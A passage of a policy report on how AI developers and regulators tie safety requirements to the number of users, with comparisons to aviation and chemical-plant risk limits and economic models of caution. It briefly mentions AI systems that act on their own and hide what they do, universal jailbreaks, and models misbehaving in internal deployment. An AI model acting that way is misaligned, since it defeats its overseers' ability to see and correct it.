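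Rules that apply to all leading developers would reduce this pressure, at least among companies that the same government can regulate. Developers can also give up less when they stage a release by restricting only the riskiest uses instead of the whole model. Anthropic could sell Fable 5 to the public while its classifiers blocked most questions about biology, and it planned to narrow those limits later. Even when rivals soon release similar models, a delay can be useful if people use the time to prepare, as the Glasswing partners did by fixing their software.

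A developer can't take back open weights after it discovers a mistake. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within three days of launching it, but OpenAI could not have withdrawn GPT-2. Developers usually address this by offering the model on their own servers first and publishing the weights last. Stability AI tried this with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version came out. Security therefore matters as much as the schedule, and Solaiman and colleagues warned that a leak becomes more likely with every partner who receives a copy. The hosted stage is also an imperfect trial for open weights, because the developer can filter requests on its own servers, but anyone with the weights can run the model without the filters.

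## Rules that tie safety requirements to the number of users

When a developer releases a model in stages, it usually decides for itself how much protection each new group of users needs. A rule could limit that discretion by requiring stronger safeguards above a certain number of users. The European Union has such a rule for online services, and engineers in other industries have long based safety limits on how many people a failure could hurt. AI developers' own safety frameworks contain almost no rules like these.

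### Developers' safety frameworks

In their frontier safety policies, AI companies set out safety thresholds and what they will do when a model reaches one. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which describes the thresholds as levels of capability.

Anthropic comes closest to including use. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was still the newest version Anthropic (2026) listed on December 2. A table in the policy has four entries under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". Three describe what a model can do, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The fourth covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some ability to act on their own and hide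 what they are doing.

The fourth threshold depends partly on how important a system's use is, rather than how much it is used. An agent that helps a few hundred Anthropic researchers train new models could cross it, while a homework chatbot with a billion users might not.

Anthropic cited large numbers of users in the policy's changelog when it narrowed a requirement in May 2025. It stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders. It explained that the relevant weapons risk involved "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models", and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than the theft of a model.

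Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. Growth in use doesn't trigger a new analysis, so if an older model's users increased tenfold, the company could wait for the next regular report.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for capabilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. Its only condition about the size of a deployment applies to use by OpenAI's own staff. If a model reaches the High level in hacking, the company must have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before "large-scale internal deployment". The framework doesn't define "large-scale". The requirements for a public release don't depend on how many users OpenAI expects.

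Under OpenAI's framework, some changes after a release can lead to a new review. The examples given are letting customers fine-tune a model, publishing its weights and adding significant features. Gaining far more users than expected is not among them. The framework lists gradually widening access only as one of many possible safeguards.

OpenAI applied its highest threshold, Critical, for the first time in 2026. *Path to Astra* explains that Astra reached this level because, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This finding triggered stronger safeguards, regardless of how many people would use Astra. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so later versions may treat use differently.

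The Preparedness Framework also leaves out many of the harms that grow most directly with the number of users. It counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The risks it tracks most closely must also cause harm that is immediate or that nobody can stop once it has begun. The harm from a chatbot that reinforces a few users' delusions every week would not qualify, even if it added up to a large total over several years. OpenAI handles such problems under other policies.

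A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), covers scale more fully. OpenAI published it in May to explain how the company complies with new laws in California and the EU. Under the framework, when OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers "the scale and probability of harm" and how it will release and distribute the model. It also records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk might no longer hold. Staff could list "more than 100 million weekly users" as one such condition, but the framework doesn't require them to give a number.

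For models that the EU's rules cover, OpenAI also promises to update its safety report if changes in a model's use materially increase the risk. This is the clearest way unexpected growth could lead to a new assessment. But the company decides what counts as material, and does so after the growth has happened.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also based on levels of capability. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, says the framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". Severity depends partly on how many people a failure could hurt, but considering severity isn't the same as setting a threshold for the number of users.

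Capability thresholds have a practical advantage over limits based on use, because a developer can test a model before release without forecasting its use. They also suit dangers that a single user could cause. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for a model that can provide it, even if few other people use that model, so a low forecast of use would be a poor reason to expect no attackers. Failures in ordinary conversations, however, increase with use.

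### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing before they start training, so they can know whether a model will reach the threshold long before they know how many people will use it.

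The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this decision. Five concern the model itself: its size, training data, training computation, types of input and output, and capabilities. The other two concern use:

- **Reach:** whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The law presumes that it does once the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.
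- **End-users:** the number of registered end-users, for which the law gives no threshold.

Reaching 10,000 business users doesn't automatically bring a model under the stricter rules, because the presumption settles only one of the criteria the Commission considers. The number is also a rough measure of exposure, because a model could have 10,000 business customers who hardly use it, or one that builds it into an app for 100 million people. Only businesses that already have access count, so a forecast of 10,000 would not meet the test.

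Developers can voluntarily use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter lists possible sources of systemic risk, including the numbers of business users and end-users and how a developer releases and distributes a model. Developers who sign the code have to consider these sources, but no number of users triggers a stronger safeguard.

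Signatories also have to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards, and the code lists the accuracy of similar past assessments as a consideration. Because the number of users is one of the listed sources of risk, a developer whose last three forecasts of use were ten times too low would have good reason to choose a wider margin. The code gives no formula for widening it, though, and signatories are expected to define their levels of risk in terms of capabilities.

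The code's main assessment happens before a model goes on the market, when the developer can only estimate future use. Signatories must describe how they expect people to use the model. This could include a forecast of how many people will use it and how often, but a description of the intended purposes might be enough.

### The Digital Services Act's line of 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026), ChatGPT had a reported average of 159 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March, about 3.5 times the threshold.

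OpenAI must now assess and reduce the systemic risks that stem from ChatGPT (Law Society of Ireland, *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, 2026). It could be fined for breaking rules such as those on illegal content (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). Designated services get four months to prepare, and PPC Land (2026) puts ChatGPT's deadline at the end of December. In early December, ChatGPT had therefore been designated, but its additional duties had not yet taken full effect.

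ChatGPT passed the threshold long before it was designated. OpenAI reported about 41 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold. According to Agence Europe, the figure in the company's next report, in October 2025, was 120 million, or 2.7 times the threshold. Designation took another ten months, and the grace period adds four more.

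Agence Europe reported that officials had hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026. Counting users caused only part of this delay, because the Commission also had to decide whether a law about platforms and search engines covered a chatbot. It has now settled that question for ChatGPT, so the next chatbot to pass 45 million users may get a quicker decision. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many other questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission supervises ChatGPT.

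The rule requires no forecast, but it gives the first 45 million users less protection than later ones. Once designated as very large, a service must assess its risks at least once a year and before adding any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. OpenAI will therefore have to assess some new ChatGPT features before releasing them to anyone in the EU, although it was able to launch ChatGPT itself in 2022 without such an assessment.

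The table shows how each set of rules treats the number of users and when its stricter duties begin.

| Rule | Role of the number of users | When stricter duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | No threshold; one entry depends on how heavily people rely on AI | When a model reaches a threshold, which can be before release |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No threshold; mentions "large-scale" internal use | Before release at the High level, during development at the Critical level |
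| AI Act: computing threshold | None | Before release, and sometimes before training ends |
| AI Act: designation by the Commission | Considers business users and end-users | After the Commission's decision |
| Code of Practice | One of many sources of risk to consider | Before release |
| Digital Services Act | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Four months after the Commission notifies the service |

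### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aircraft manufacturers have to meet numerical safety limits before their products carry passengers. For large airliners, each failure that could destroy the aircraft must have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. European and American regulators explain the origin of this number in their guidance on aircraft systems, known by the rule number 25.1309:

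1. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational causes and problems with the aircraft.
2. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators decided that new designs should be no worse.
3. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which left one per billion hours for each.

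The derivation starts from an accident rate rather than from the total number of hours that aircraft will fly. But regulators also describe such failures as "extremely improbable", meaning that they don't expect one to happen during the entire life of all aircraft of a given type. Whether a limit of one in a billion achieves that depends on how many aircraft the manufacturer sells.

Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies for 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A failure that just meets the limit of one per billion flight hours then has about a 6% chance of ever happening in the fleet. If the manufacturer sells ten times as many aircraft, the chance rises to about 45%. The larger fleet meets the same hourly limit, but regulators could hardly say they expect the failure never to happen. Even in aviation, a fixed limit on the failure rate provides less assurance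 when a product is used more widely than the rule's writers expected.

Regulators can also estimate total exposure once a problem appears. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. The agency assumed the fleet would grow from fewer than 400 aircraft to about 4,800, which was well founded because Boeing had about 5,000 orders. The agency didn't ground the aircraft in response to the estimate, and a second one crashed in March 2019.

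An AI developer could use the same arithmetic. If it will accept ten failures of a certain kind a year and expects 1 billion uses, the failure rate must be no higher than one in 100 million. If it gets 10 billion uses instead, it could have 100 failures and still meet its limit on the failure rate. An airliner's flight hours could not exceed a forecast tenfold within five days of its launch, the way ChatGPT's user numbers did, because airlines order aircraft years in advance and factories can build only so many a month.

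The time available to notice a problem differs even more. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year takes 333 years to reach a billion flight hours, while a chatbot could receive a billion requests in one day. A request is usually much less dangerous than an hour in the air, so one in a billion isn't necessarily the right limit for a chatbot. But even if the most serious failures occurred only once in a billion requests, there would be about one a day at that volume.

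Engineers can't show by testing alone that an aircraft meets the limit, because the rule of three would require 3 billion flight hours without a failure. They instead combine the failure rates of separate parts. If an aircraft becomes unsafe only when three independent systems fail in the same hour, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in that hour, the combined chance is one in a billion. An AI developer can also add layers, such as a classifier, but an attacker may find one trick that defeats both the model and the classifier. Multiplying their failure rates would then make the product look far safer than it is.

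### Lower limits for larger death tolls

Rules for chemical plants and other hazardous sites often distinguish individual risk from societal risk. Individual risk is the chance that a person at a particular place will die in an accident, regardless of how many people live nearby. Societal risk is the chance of an accident that kills many people at once, so it depends on the size of the surrounding population.

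For decades, Dutch authorities used a guideline for societal risk in which the highest acceptable yearly frequency of an accident with N or more deaths was:

F(N) = 0.001 ÷ N²

| Deaths in one accident | Highest frequency |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | Once in 1 billion years |

Under the guideline, a tenfold increase in deaths lowered the acceptable frequency by a factor of 100. If the guideline had only limited the average number of deaths a year, a factor of ten would have been enough. The larger factor reflects a judgment that one disaster with 100 deaths is worse than ten accidents with ten deaths each. Not everyone accepts that judgment. The guideline was a reference value, and local authorities could exceed it if they gave reasons. In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed a single threshold,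 under which an accident killing at least 50 people should be considered intolerable if its estimated frequency was above one in 5,000 a year.

Under such a rule, a plant can become unacceptable without any change to its equipment. Suppose a plant has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an explosion that would kill everyone living nearby. With ten neighbors, the plant is well within the Dutch guideline, but with 100 it exceeds the limit tenfold. Planners can check the risk before they approve new houses, so they control the number of people exposed. An AI developer has similar control only if it caps access, as in a staged release.

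This approach fits AI failures that affect many users at once. Every user of a chatbot may get the same faulty update on the same day, whereas a broken part usually brings down one aircraft. Suppose a flawed update would kill one user in a million. With 10 million users, it would cause ten deaths, and the Dutch formula would allow such an update once in 100,000 years. With 100 million users, it would cause 100 deaths, and the limit would be once in 10 million years. A developer that underestimated its number of users by a factor of ten would therefore set a limit 100 times too lenient.

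The formula is less useful for separate failures that each harm one person, because it counts deaths per accident. If a chatbot contributed to 100 unrelated deaths over a year, each would count as an accident with a single death. A limit on the failure rate, combined with a measured number of uses, would cover those cases better. A larger audience may also include more people who want to build a biological weapon, which makes an attack more likely, but the number of deaths in an attack depends on the weapon rather than on how many people use the model.

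## Whether uncertainty about scale alone justifies stricter safety thresholds

A developer doesn't know how many people will use a release when it decides how much protection the release needs. It may seem obvious that the developer should play safe and make its safety thresholds stricter, for example by requiring strong safeguards at a lower level of capability. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A release does more harm if more people use it.
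2. Use is uncertain and may far exceed the developer's forecast.
3. The expected harm is therefore greater than the forecast implies.
4. The benefits of wider use don't make up for the extra harm.
5. No cheaper remedy would work as well.
6. Developers should therefore make their safety thresholds stricter.

### Correcting a forecast that is too low

Developers sometimes overestimate use as well. OpenAI had fewer ChatGPT users at the end of 2025 than it had planned for, and many releases attract hardly anyone. But these overestimates don't offset the underestimates, because successful releases exceed their forecasts by far more users than unsuccessful ones fall short.

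The developer therefore needs the mean uptake to estimate expected harm, but a typical guess is closer to the median. In the earlier example of lognormal uptake, the mean was 7.4 times the median, so multiplying the failure rate by the median would give less than a seventh of the expected failures.

Using a forecast's mean instead of its median corrects the estimate of risk without adding extra caution. The median house loses nothing to fire in a given year, but an insurer that charged nothing for fire insurance would soon go bankrupt. Even an insurer that didn't mind taking risks would charge for the average loss. Similarly, a developer that corrects its forecast may find that a release exceeds its risk threshold, even though the threshold hasn't changed.

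Capability thresholds are harder to correct because they don't include a number of users, though whoever set them may have had one in mind. A company that expected 100,000 users might decide that a model could give slightly unreliable medical advice without special safeguards, but choose a stricter threshold if it expected 10 million. Correcting the forecast would then be a good reason to change the threshold.

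Greater uncertainty can also raise the mean, as it did in the lognormal example, but a developer that uses the mean has already accounted for this. To find out whether uncertainty matters in any other way, we have to compare releases with the same mean.

### Three ways harm can grow with use

Suppose one chatbot will have exactly 5.05 million users, while another has an even chance of getting 100,000 or 10 million, so both have an expected 5.05 million users. Each chatbot causes an average of one serious failure per million users, and the organizations that deal with these failures can handle those from up to 6 million users.

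| | Exactly 5.05 million users | Even chance of 100,000 or 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 99% | 55% |
| Average number of users beyond capacity | 0 | 2 million |

The figures for the uncertain chatbot are averages of its two outcomes:

- **Failures:** (0.1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.05.
- **Chance of at least one:** about 9.5% with 100,000 users and almost 100% with 10 million, for an average of 55%.
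- **Users beyond capacity:** none with 100,000 users and 4 million with 10 million, for an average of 2 million.

For a given expected level of use, uncertainty about scale does not change the expected number of failures, because failures grow in proportion to use. It lowers the chance of at least one failure, because that chance levels off as use grows. It raises the expected overload, because overload grows faster as use rises. The effect of uncertainty on expected harm therefore depends on how harm grows with use.

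The harm from an assistant's bad advice is roughly proportional to the number of people who use it. If a chatbot gives one person the wrong drug dose, that doesn't make its mistake with another person any worse, so ten times as many users should mean about ten times as much harm. The developer therefore needs to estimate only the mean number of users, and uncertainty around that mean is no reason for a stricter threshold. Harm may even grow more slowly than use, because a developer with more users can discover a problem sooner and fix it for everyone.

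Harm from determined attackers may level off as the number of users grows. Suppose one user in a million would get enough help from the chatbot to carry out a catastrophic attack, and a second attack would add little to the damage. The risk then depends mainly on the chance of at least one attack, which is lower for the chatbot with an uncertain number of users. That chance is still a terrible 55%, and a developer that had planned for only 100,000 users would have estimated it at 9.5%. The developer should correct that estimate, but uncertainty about scale gives it no further reason to worry.

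This effect almost disappears when attacks are very unlikely. If only one user in a billion would carry out a successful attack, the chance of at least one attack is about 0.5% for both chatbots. The number of users also hardly matters if attackers seek out the most capable model. A strict capability threshold then makes sense simply because an attack would be so destructive.

Harm grows faster when a release overloads an emergency service. In October 2025, teenagers used AI to make realistic pictures of a homeless man in their home and sent them to their parents, some of whom called the police. Police1, a news site for police officers, reported that some of the teenagers used Google Gemini or Snapchat filters. The Round Rock Police Department's *Viral social media trend causing misuse of emergency services* describes two such calls in one weekend in Texas and warns that false reports can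 delay responses to real emergencies.

Two hoax calls don't overload a police department, but many more could. Suppose an emergency center can answer 100 calls an hour and gets 90 real ones. Five hoaxes an hour would leave no call unanswered, 20 would leave 10 unanswered, and 40 would leave 30 unanswered. Doubling the hoaxes from 20 to 40 would triple the unanswered calls.

It isn't always clear whether to count wasted capacity as harm. The OECD's *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings* (2025), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, includes assessments of several news reports about the prank. One treats the diversion of police as a hazard that had not yet caused harm, while another counts the wasted resources as harm.

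In 2024, Stanford researchers warned that NCMEC, the center that runs the US tip line for child sexual abuse material, lacked the resources to deal with a growing number of AI-generated images, according to NCJA's *Tip Line Overwhelmed by AI-Generated Child Abuse Material*. Its small staff was already struggling, and many of the tips were incomplete or inaccurate. In 2025, NCMEC alerted law enforcement to over 53,000 reports that were urgent or involved a child in immediate danger. If staff have to sort through more reports of fake images, they may take longer to find those children.

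Capacity can grow too, sometimes because of AI. Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) reports that some short-staffed centers now use AI to handle non-emergency calls. Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42% of 911 centers are using, testing or evaluating AI, although that figure includes centers that may never adopt it. New capacity takes time to set up, so it helps more with a slow increase in calls than a sudden one.

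Uncertainty about scale adds to the expected overload only if responders' capacity lies between the possible numbers of users. If responders could cope with 12 million users, neither chatbot would overload them. If they could cope with only 50,000, both would exceed that limit by an average of 5 million. A developer using this argument therefore has to find out how many users responders, including its own safety team, could cope with.

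### When benefits grow with harm

Wider use also brings more benefits. Suppose a chatbot provides $10 of benefit and does $1 of harm for each user. The benefits are ten times the harm whether it has 100,000 users or 10 million, so uncertainty about scale is no reason to hold it back. If it instead provided $1 of benefit and did $10 of harm for each user, it would do more harm than good at any scale, and a perfect forecast of its use wouldn't make it worth releasing.

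Scale still affects how much a developer should spend on safeguards, because some safeguards cost the same however many people use the product. Suppose a filter costs $1 million to build and prevents 50 cents of harm per user. With 100,000 users, it would prevent only $50,000 of harm, but with the uncertain chatbot it would prevent about $2.5 million on average. The filter is worth building if the mean number of users is above 2 million. A developer that relied on a low forecast would wrongly reject it, even if the chatbot's benefits were always greater than its harm.

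Uncertainty itself can change the decision if benefits are proportional to use but harm grows faster than use. Suppose each user gains $1, and each user beyond the responders' capacity of 6 million causes $3 of harm. The chatbot with exactly 5.05 million users has a net benefit of $5.05 million. The chatbot with an uncertain number of users has the same average benefit but an average harm of $6 million, for a net loss of $950,000. A developer would therefore be right to treat the two chatbots differently, even if its estimate of the mean number of users were perfectly accurate.

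### Who gains and who is harmed

A comparison of total benefits and harms ignores who receives them. The help one person gets with homework from a chatbot does not compensate a stranger whose emergency call goes unanswered. People may reasonably demand more protection from harm that others impose on them than from risks they choose to take, but this reason for stricter thresholds would apply even if the number of users were known.

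Companies may also adopt a risky technology too fast because they bear only part of the harm, as Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) show with an economic model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. For example, disinformation could damage democracy while making money for the social media company that spreads it.

A developer can even prefer uncertainty if bankruptcy limits how much it can lose. Suppose each failure does $1 billion of damage, and the developer can pay no more than $5 billion. With exactly 5.05 million users, the average damage is $5.05 billion and the developer pays nearly all of it. With the uncertain chatbot, it pays about $100 million if few people use it and $5 billion if many do, an average of $2.55 billion. Uncertainty roughly halves the developer's average loss, while society's stays the same.

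Competition makes it harder for a company to be cautious on its own. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, an economic analysis of precaution, explains why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. This is a good argument for outside rules or liability. Uncertainty about scale makes the problem worse, but companies would face this pressure even if they knew how widely their releases would be used.

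### Harm that nobody can undo

Irreversible harm can make caution worthwhile even for someone who cares only about average outcomes. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can reduce its expected net benefits "in certain important cases", which generally justifies restricting the activity somewhat.

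Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming now or wait until scientists know more about the forest's value. If it waits, it can still clear the forest later, but it can't undo the clearing. The value of what it could learn by waiting is called quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, explains that this value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, so waiting has no quasi-option value if nobody will know more afterwards.

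For an AI release, the best way to learn may be to let people use it. The economist Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, modeled this choice over two periods. Benefits and harm are both proportional to use, and a larger release is more likely to reveal a harmful technology. Here is an example with invented numbers:

- A full release brings a benefit of 1 in each period.
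- There is a 30% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does 4 of damage in each period.
- The average result in the first period is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2.
- If the developer can withdraw a harmful release after the first period, the average result in the second is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and the total is +0.5.
- If it can't withdraw the release, it loses another 0.2 on average, and the total is −0.4.

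The release is worthwhile only if the developer can withdraw it. When withdrawal is possible, the chance to learn from the release is a reason to release sooner, which supports a looser safety threshold.

Irreversibility makes a smaller start more attractive to a fairly optimistic developer. If the chance of harm is 20% instead of 30%, an irreversible full release has an average total of +0.4. Starting with two thirds of the users and expanding only if no harm appears raises that to about +0.47. Gans found that learning can also justify a limited release by a more pessimistic developer who would otherwise release nothing, unless harm is too likely.

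Acemoglu and Lensman assumed instead that society learns about the danger over time, however many people use the technology. They found that adoption should be gradual, even if decision-makers are neutral about risk. Their result depends on irreversibility. If every industry could switch back as soon as a disaster occurred, their model would give no reason to wait. They also assumed that more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption.

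Each assumption about learning fits some AI risks. A developer can look for ways around a model's safeguards before release, so a delay for testing may reveal a great deal. But it may take months of real use to find out how a chatbot affects lonely people who talk to it every day.

Economists disagree about how widely irreversibility justifies caution. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argued that earlier researchers had been too quick to find exceptions, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, called the economic basis for such caution weak because other effects can work against it. For example, people facing a more uncertain future may want to save more for it.

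Ignoring the value of waiting may also matter less than other errors. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than questions about what the forests were worth. For an AI release, correcting a usage forecast that is ten times too low may similarly matter more than calculating the value of a delay.

### The costs of being too cautious

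In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) criticized a strong version of the precautionary principle, which would require regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He pointed out that regulation creates risks too, so the strong principle would forbid both regulating and not regulating. Long drug trials protect people from unsafe medicines, but some patients may die while waiting for a drug that works. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal.

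A strict AI threshold can do the same kinds of harm. An AI medical assistant can't help anyone while its release is delayed, and people who can't use a well-protected chatbot may switch to one with fewer safeguards. But Sunstein accepted a weaker version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious threat. A developer needs only this weaker version to justify allowing for the chance that a release will reach 10 million users.

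Some people support a stricter rule, called maximin, when nobody can estimate the probabilities. Under this rule, a decision maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's defense of maximin. Gardiner would apply it if there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable and realistic, and people care little about what they would give up to avoid it.

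Sunstein doubts that people would give up only a little by eliminating AI's worst outcomes, since doing so would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He gives the example of a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, even though the possible loss is tiny compared with the possible gain. In *Maximin* (2020), he called the rule "a terrible idea" in general but attractive under certain conditions, such as when the worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable.

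Uncertainty about scale is rarely so extreme. A developer knows that its users can't outnumber the world's population, and it can look up how many people used earlier products. When the possible range is known, Sunstein recommends break-even analysis, which means working out how large a benefit has to be to justify the cost. The developer deciding on the $1 million filter only has to judge whether the mean is above 2 million users. It may know far less about how bad the worst failure could be, and that may be a better reason for a strict threshold.

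One can reject the strong precautionary principle and still oppose some releases. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik objects to rules that put nearly all of the burden of proof on one side, but argues that expected values already justify a high degree of caution about new and transformative technologies. In an expected-value calculation, a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a likely benefit.

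### Stricter thresholds, caps and reassessment

Even if uncertainty about scale increases expected harm, a stricter threshold may not be the least burdensome way to reduce it. A developer could instead cap the number of users, or promise to reassess the release when use passes a set multiple of the forecast.

Suppose the developer of the uncertain chatbot forecasts 100,000 users and can add safeguards that prevent half of all later failures. The table compares adding them before the release, capping access at 6 million users, and adding them only if the number of users reaches ten times the forecast. It assumes the developer can reassess immediately.

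| Remedy | Average failures | Cost if the chatbot stays small | Cost if it becomes popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.05 | None | None |
| Stricter threshold: safeguards before release | 2.5 | Full cost of safeguards | Full cost of safeguards |
| Cap at 6 million users | 3.05 | None | 4 million people can't use it |
| Reassessment at 1 million users | 2.8 | Counting users | Review and safeguards |

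Reassessment prevents nearly as many failures as the stricter threshold, and the developer pays for the safeguards only half the time. If the chatbot stays small, safeguards added before release would prevent an average of only 0.05 failures. For harm that grows in proportion to use, such as bad advice, reassessment is therefore probably the better choice unless the safeguards are cheap.

A cap on users works best when the harm comes from overload. In the example where each user gains $1 and each user beyond capacity causes $3 of harm, the uncertain chatbot had an average net loss of $950,000. With a cap at 6 million users, it would have an average net gain of $3.05 million. A threshold that blocked the release would also prevent the loss, but nobody would benefit.

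A cap or reassessment is little help against a catastrophic attacker, who could be among the first 1,000 users. The developer has to add safeguards before release or withhold the dangerous capability, but it may not need to restrict everything else. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it can be worthwhile to prohibit a technology in the areas where it could do the most harm until the risk is low enough, much as Anthropic blocked certain topics in Fable 5.

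Reassessment also fails if use grows faster than the developer can respond. If a chatbot with 1 million users grows by 10% a day, it will pass 10 million in 25 days, so a month-long review would finish too late. At 10% a week, it would have only 1.4 million by then. To start the review early enough, the developer can divide the number of users its responders can handle by the factor by which use is expected to grow during the review. If responders can handle 6 million users and use could triple before the review ends, the review should begin at 2 million. Pausing new sign-ups during the review would help if the growth estimate is also too low.

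If the trigger is a multiple of the forecast, a developer could avoid a review by forecasting a huge number of users. Regulators could prevent this by requiring the developer to prepare safeguards for as many users as it forecasts. A high forecast would then delay the review but make the initial preparations more expensive. Regulators could also set a fixed number of users that triggers a review regardless of the forecast.

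Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, make a theoretical case for a cap that changes over time. In their model, a company may know more than the regulator about a technology's dangers but doesn't bear all of the harm. The regulator limits how far the company can expand in each period and adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. The company can expand more slowly if it knows something worrying. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences their model allows. If the number of possible levels of use is finite, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

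The proof supports caps on a technology's scale more than fixed capability thresholds, but it holds only if the regulator can measure and limit that scale. It also doesn't give a number for the cap, which would depend on how likely and how serious the harm is. Slower expansion can also give people time to develop protections.

A limited release is useful only if someone is prepared to act on the results. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of companies deciding whether to adopt AI, finds that uncertainty can make it worthwhile either to wait or to run a limited trial. The trial is valuable because it helps the company make a better decision later. If an AI developer has already promised investors that everyone will have access next month, capping access now may delay some harm, but what the developer learns won't change the decision.

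### Why open weights leave fewer remedies

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't cap the number of users, even if it limits downloads from its own site. It also can't reliably reassess the release, because downloads might stay at twice the forecast while the number of users grows a hundredfold. Even if the developer discovers this growth, it can't add safeguards to other people's copies or withdraw them, though a review could still influence its next model and a warning might help people protect themselves.

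The argument for stricter thresholds is stronger for open weights than for a model the developer runs on its own servers, because safeguards have to work before publication and people who have the weights may be able to remove them. For the most dangerous capabilities, withholding the weights may be the only dependable protection. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit wouldn't solve this problem. They assume that nobody can reverse the technology's spread, as with open weights, but also that the regulator can still control its further spread.

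A developer can keep both remedies for a while by offering the model on its own servers first. Researchers and companies that need their own copies have to wait, so the delay is worthwhile only while the developer is learning something that could change its decision about publishing the weights.
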